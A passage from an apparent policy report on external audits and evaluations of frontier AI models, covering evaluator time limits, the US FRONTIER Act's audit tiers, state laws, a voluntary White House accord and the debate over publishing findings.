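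Even AL1 would give evaluators much more time than they have had. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 2026 SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra. A team with four days may be unable to rerun a doubtful result, so it has to either publish the result and say that it is doubtful, or leave it out.

### American bills, state laws and a voluntary accord

In the United States, the most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements depend on the developer's size. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article critical of the bill in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes two main tiers.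 Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo a yearly independent audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers would also have to hire licensed verifiers to judge whether the plan is good enough, including for models used only inside the company. This top tier covers companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years.

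An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its plan, and not whether the plan is adequate, would have to pass a company that follows a weak one.

The bill was not yet close to becoming law in the autumn. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought Congress could combine it with related bills for a vote in December.

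It would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of its co-sponsor Lori Trahan. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). If Congress weakened the audits but still overrode the state laws, developers could have fewer obligations than before.

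On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

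The table compares the EU Code with the two federal measures. Dashes mark terms that these sources don't specify.

| Measure | Status | Outside check | Independence of the evaluator | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use; signing is voluntary | Yes, with two exemptions | Required | Summary for the public, full report for the AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before a House committee in September 2026 | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed verifiers for very large ones | Rules on conflicts of interest | Risk plan and information about models |
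| White House Accord | Signed; voluntary | External auditor | – | – |

### The dispute over compulsory audits and publication

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed compulsory third-party reviews. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both favour disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. But a company can support audits and still oppose publishing the findings, and the two sides may want different amounts of disclosure.

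Amuse on X warns that a shortage of licensed verifiers could keep new companies out of the market. If only three firms qualified and each appointment took nine months, the wait could do as much damage as a ban. The bill's high thresholds would protect small companies at first, and a federal watchdog would have to examine the market for verifiers every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer says third-party audits are not enough and wants the government itself to review the most advanced models.

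Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but argued that rules written into law can't keep up with the technology. It prefers competing verifiers that can improve their methods and can lose their licences if their work proves unreliable. Competition could also reward leniency, because developers would hire the verifiers, just as the polluting plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors. Published reports would make lenient verifiers easier to spot.

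The Canadian institute warns that rigid reporting rules can encourage companies to game them. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. They also found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of their criteria, so the effort required is a weak objection to publishing a description of a test.

Developers have a better case for keeping their prompting methods and training data private. But a law could still require them to show this material to a named outsider and publish what that person examined and concluded. Contracts that let a developer redact an evaluator's report do not always guarantee these steps.
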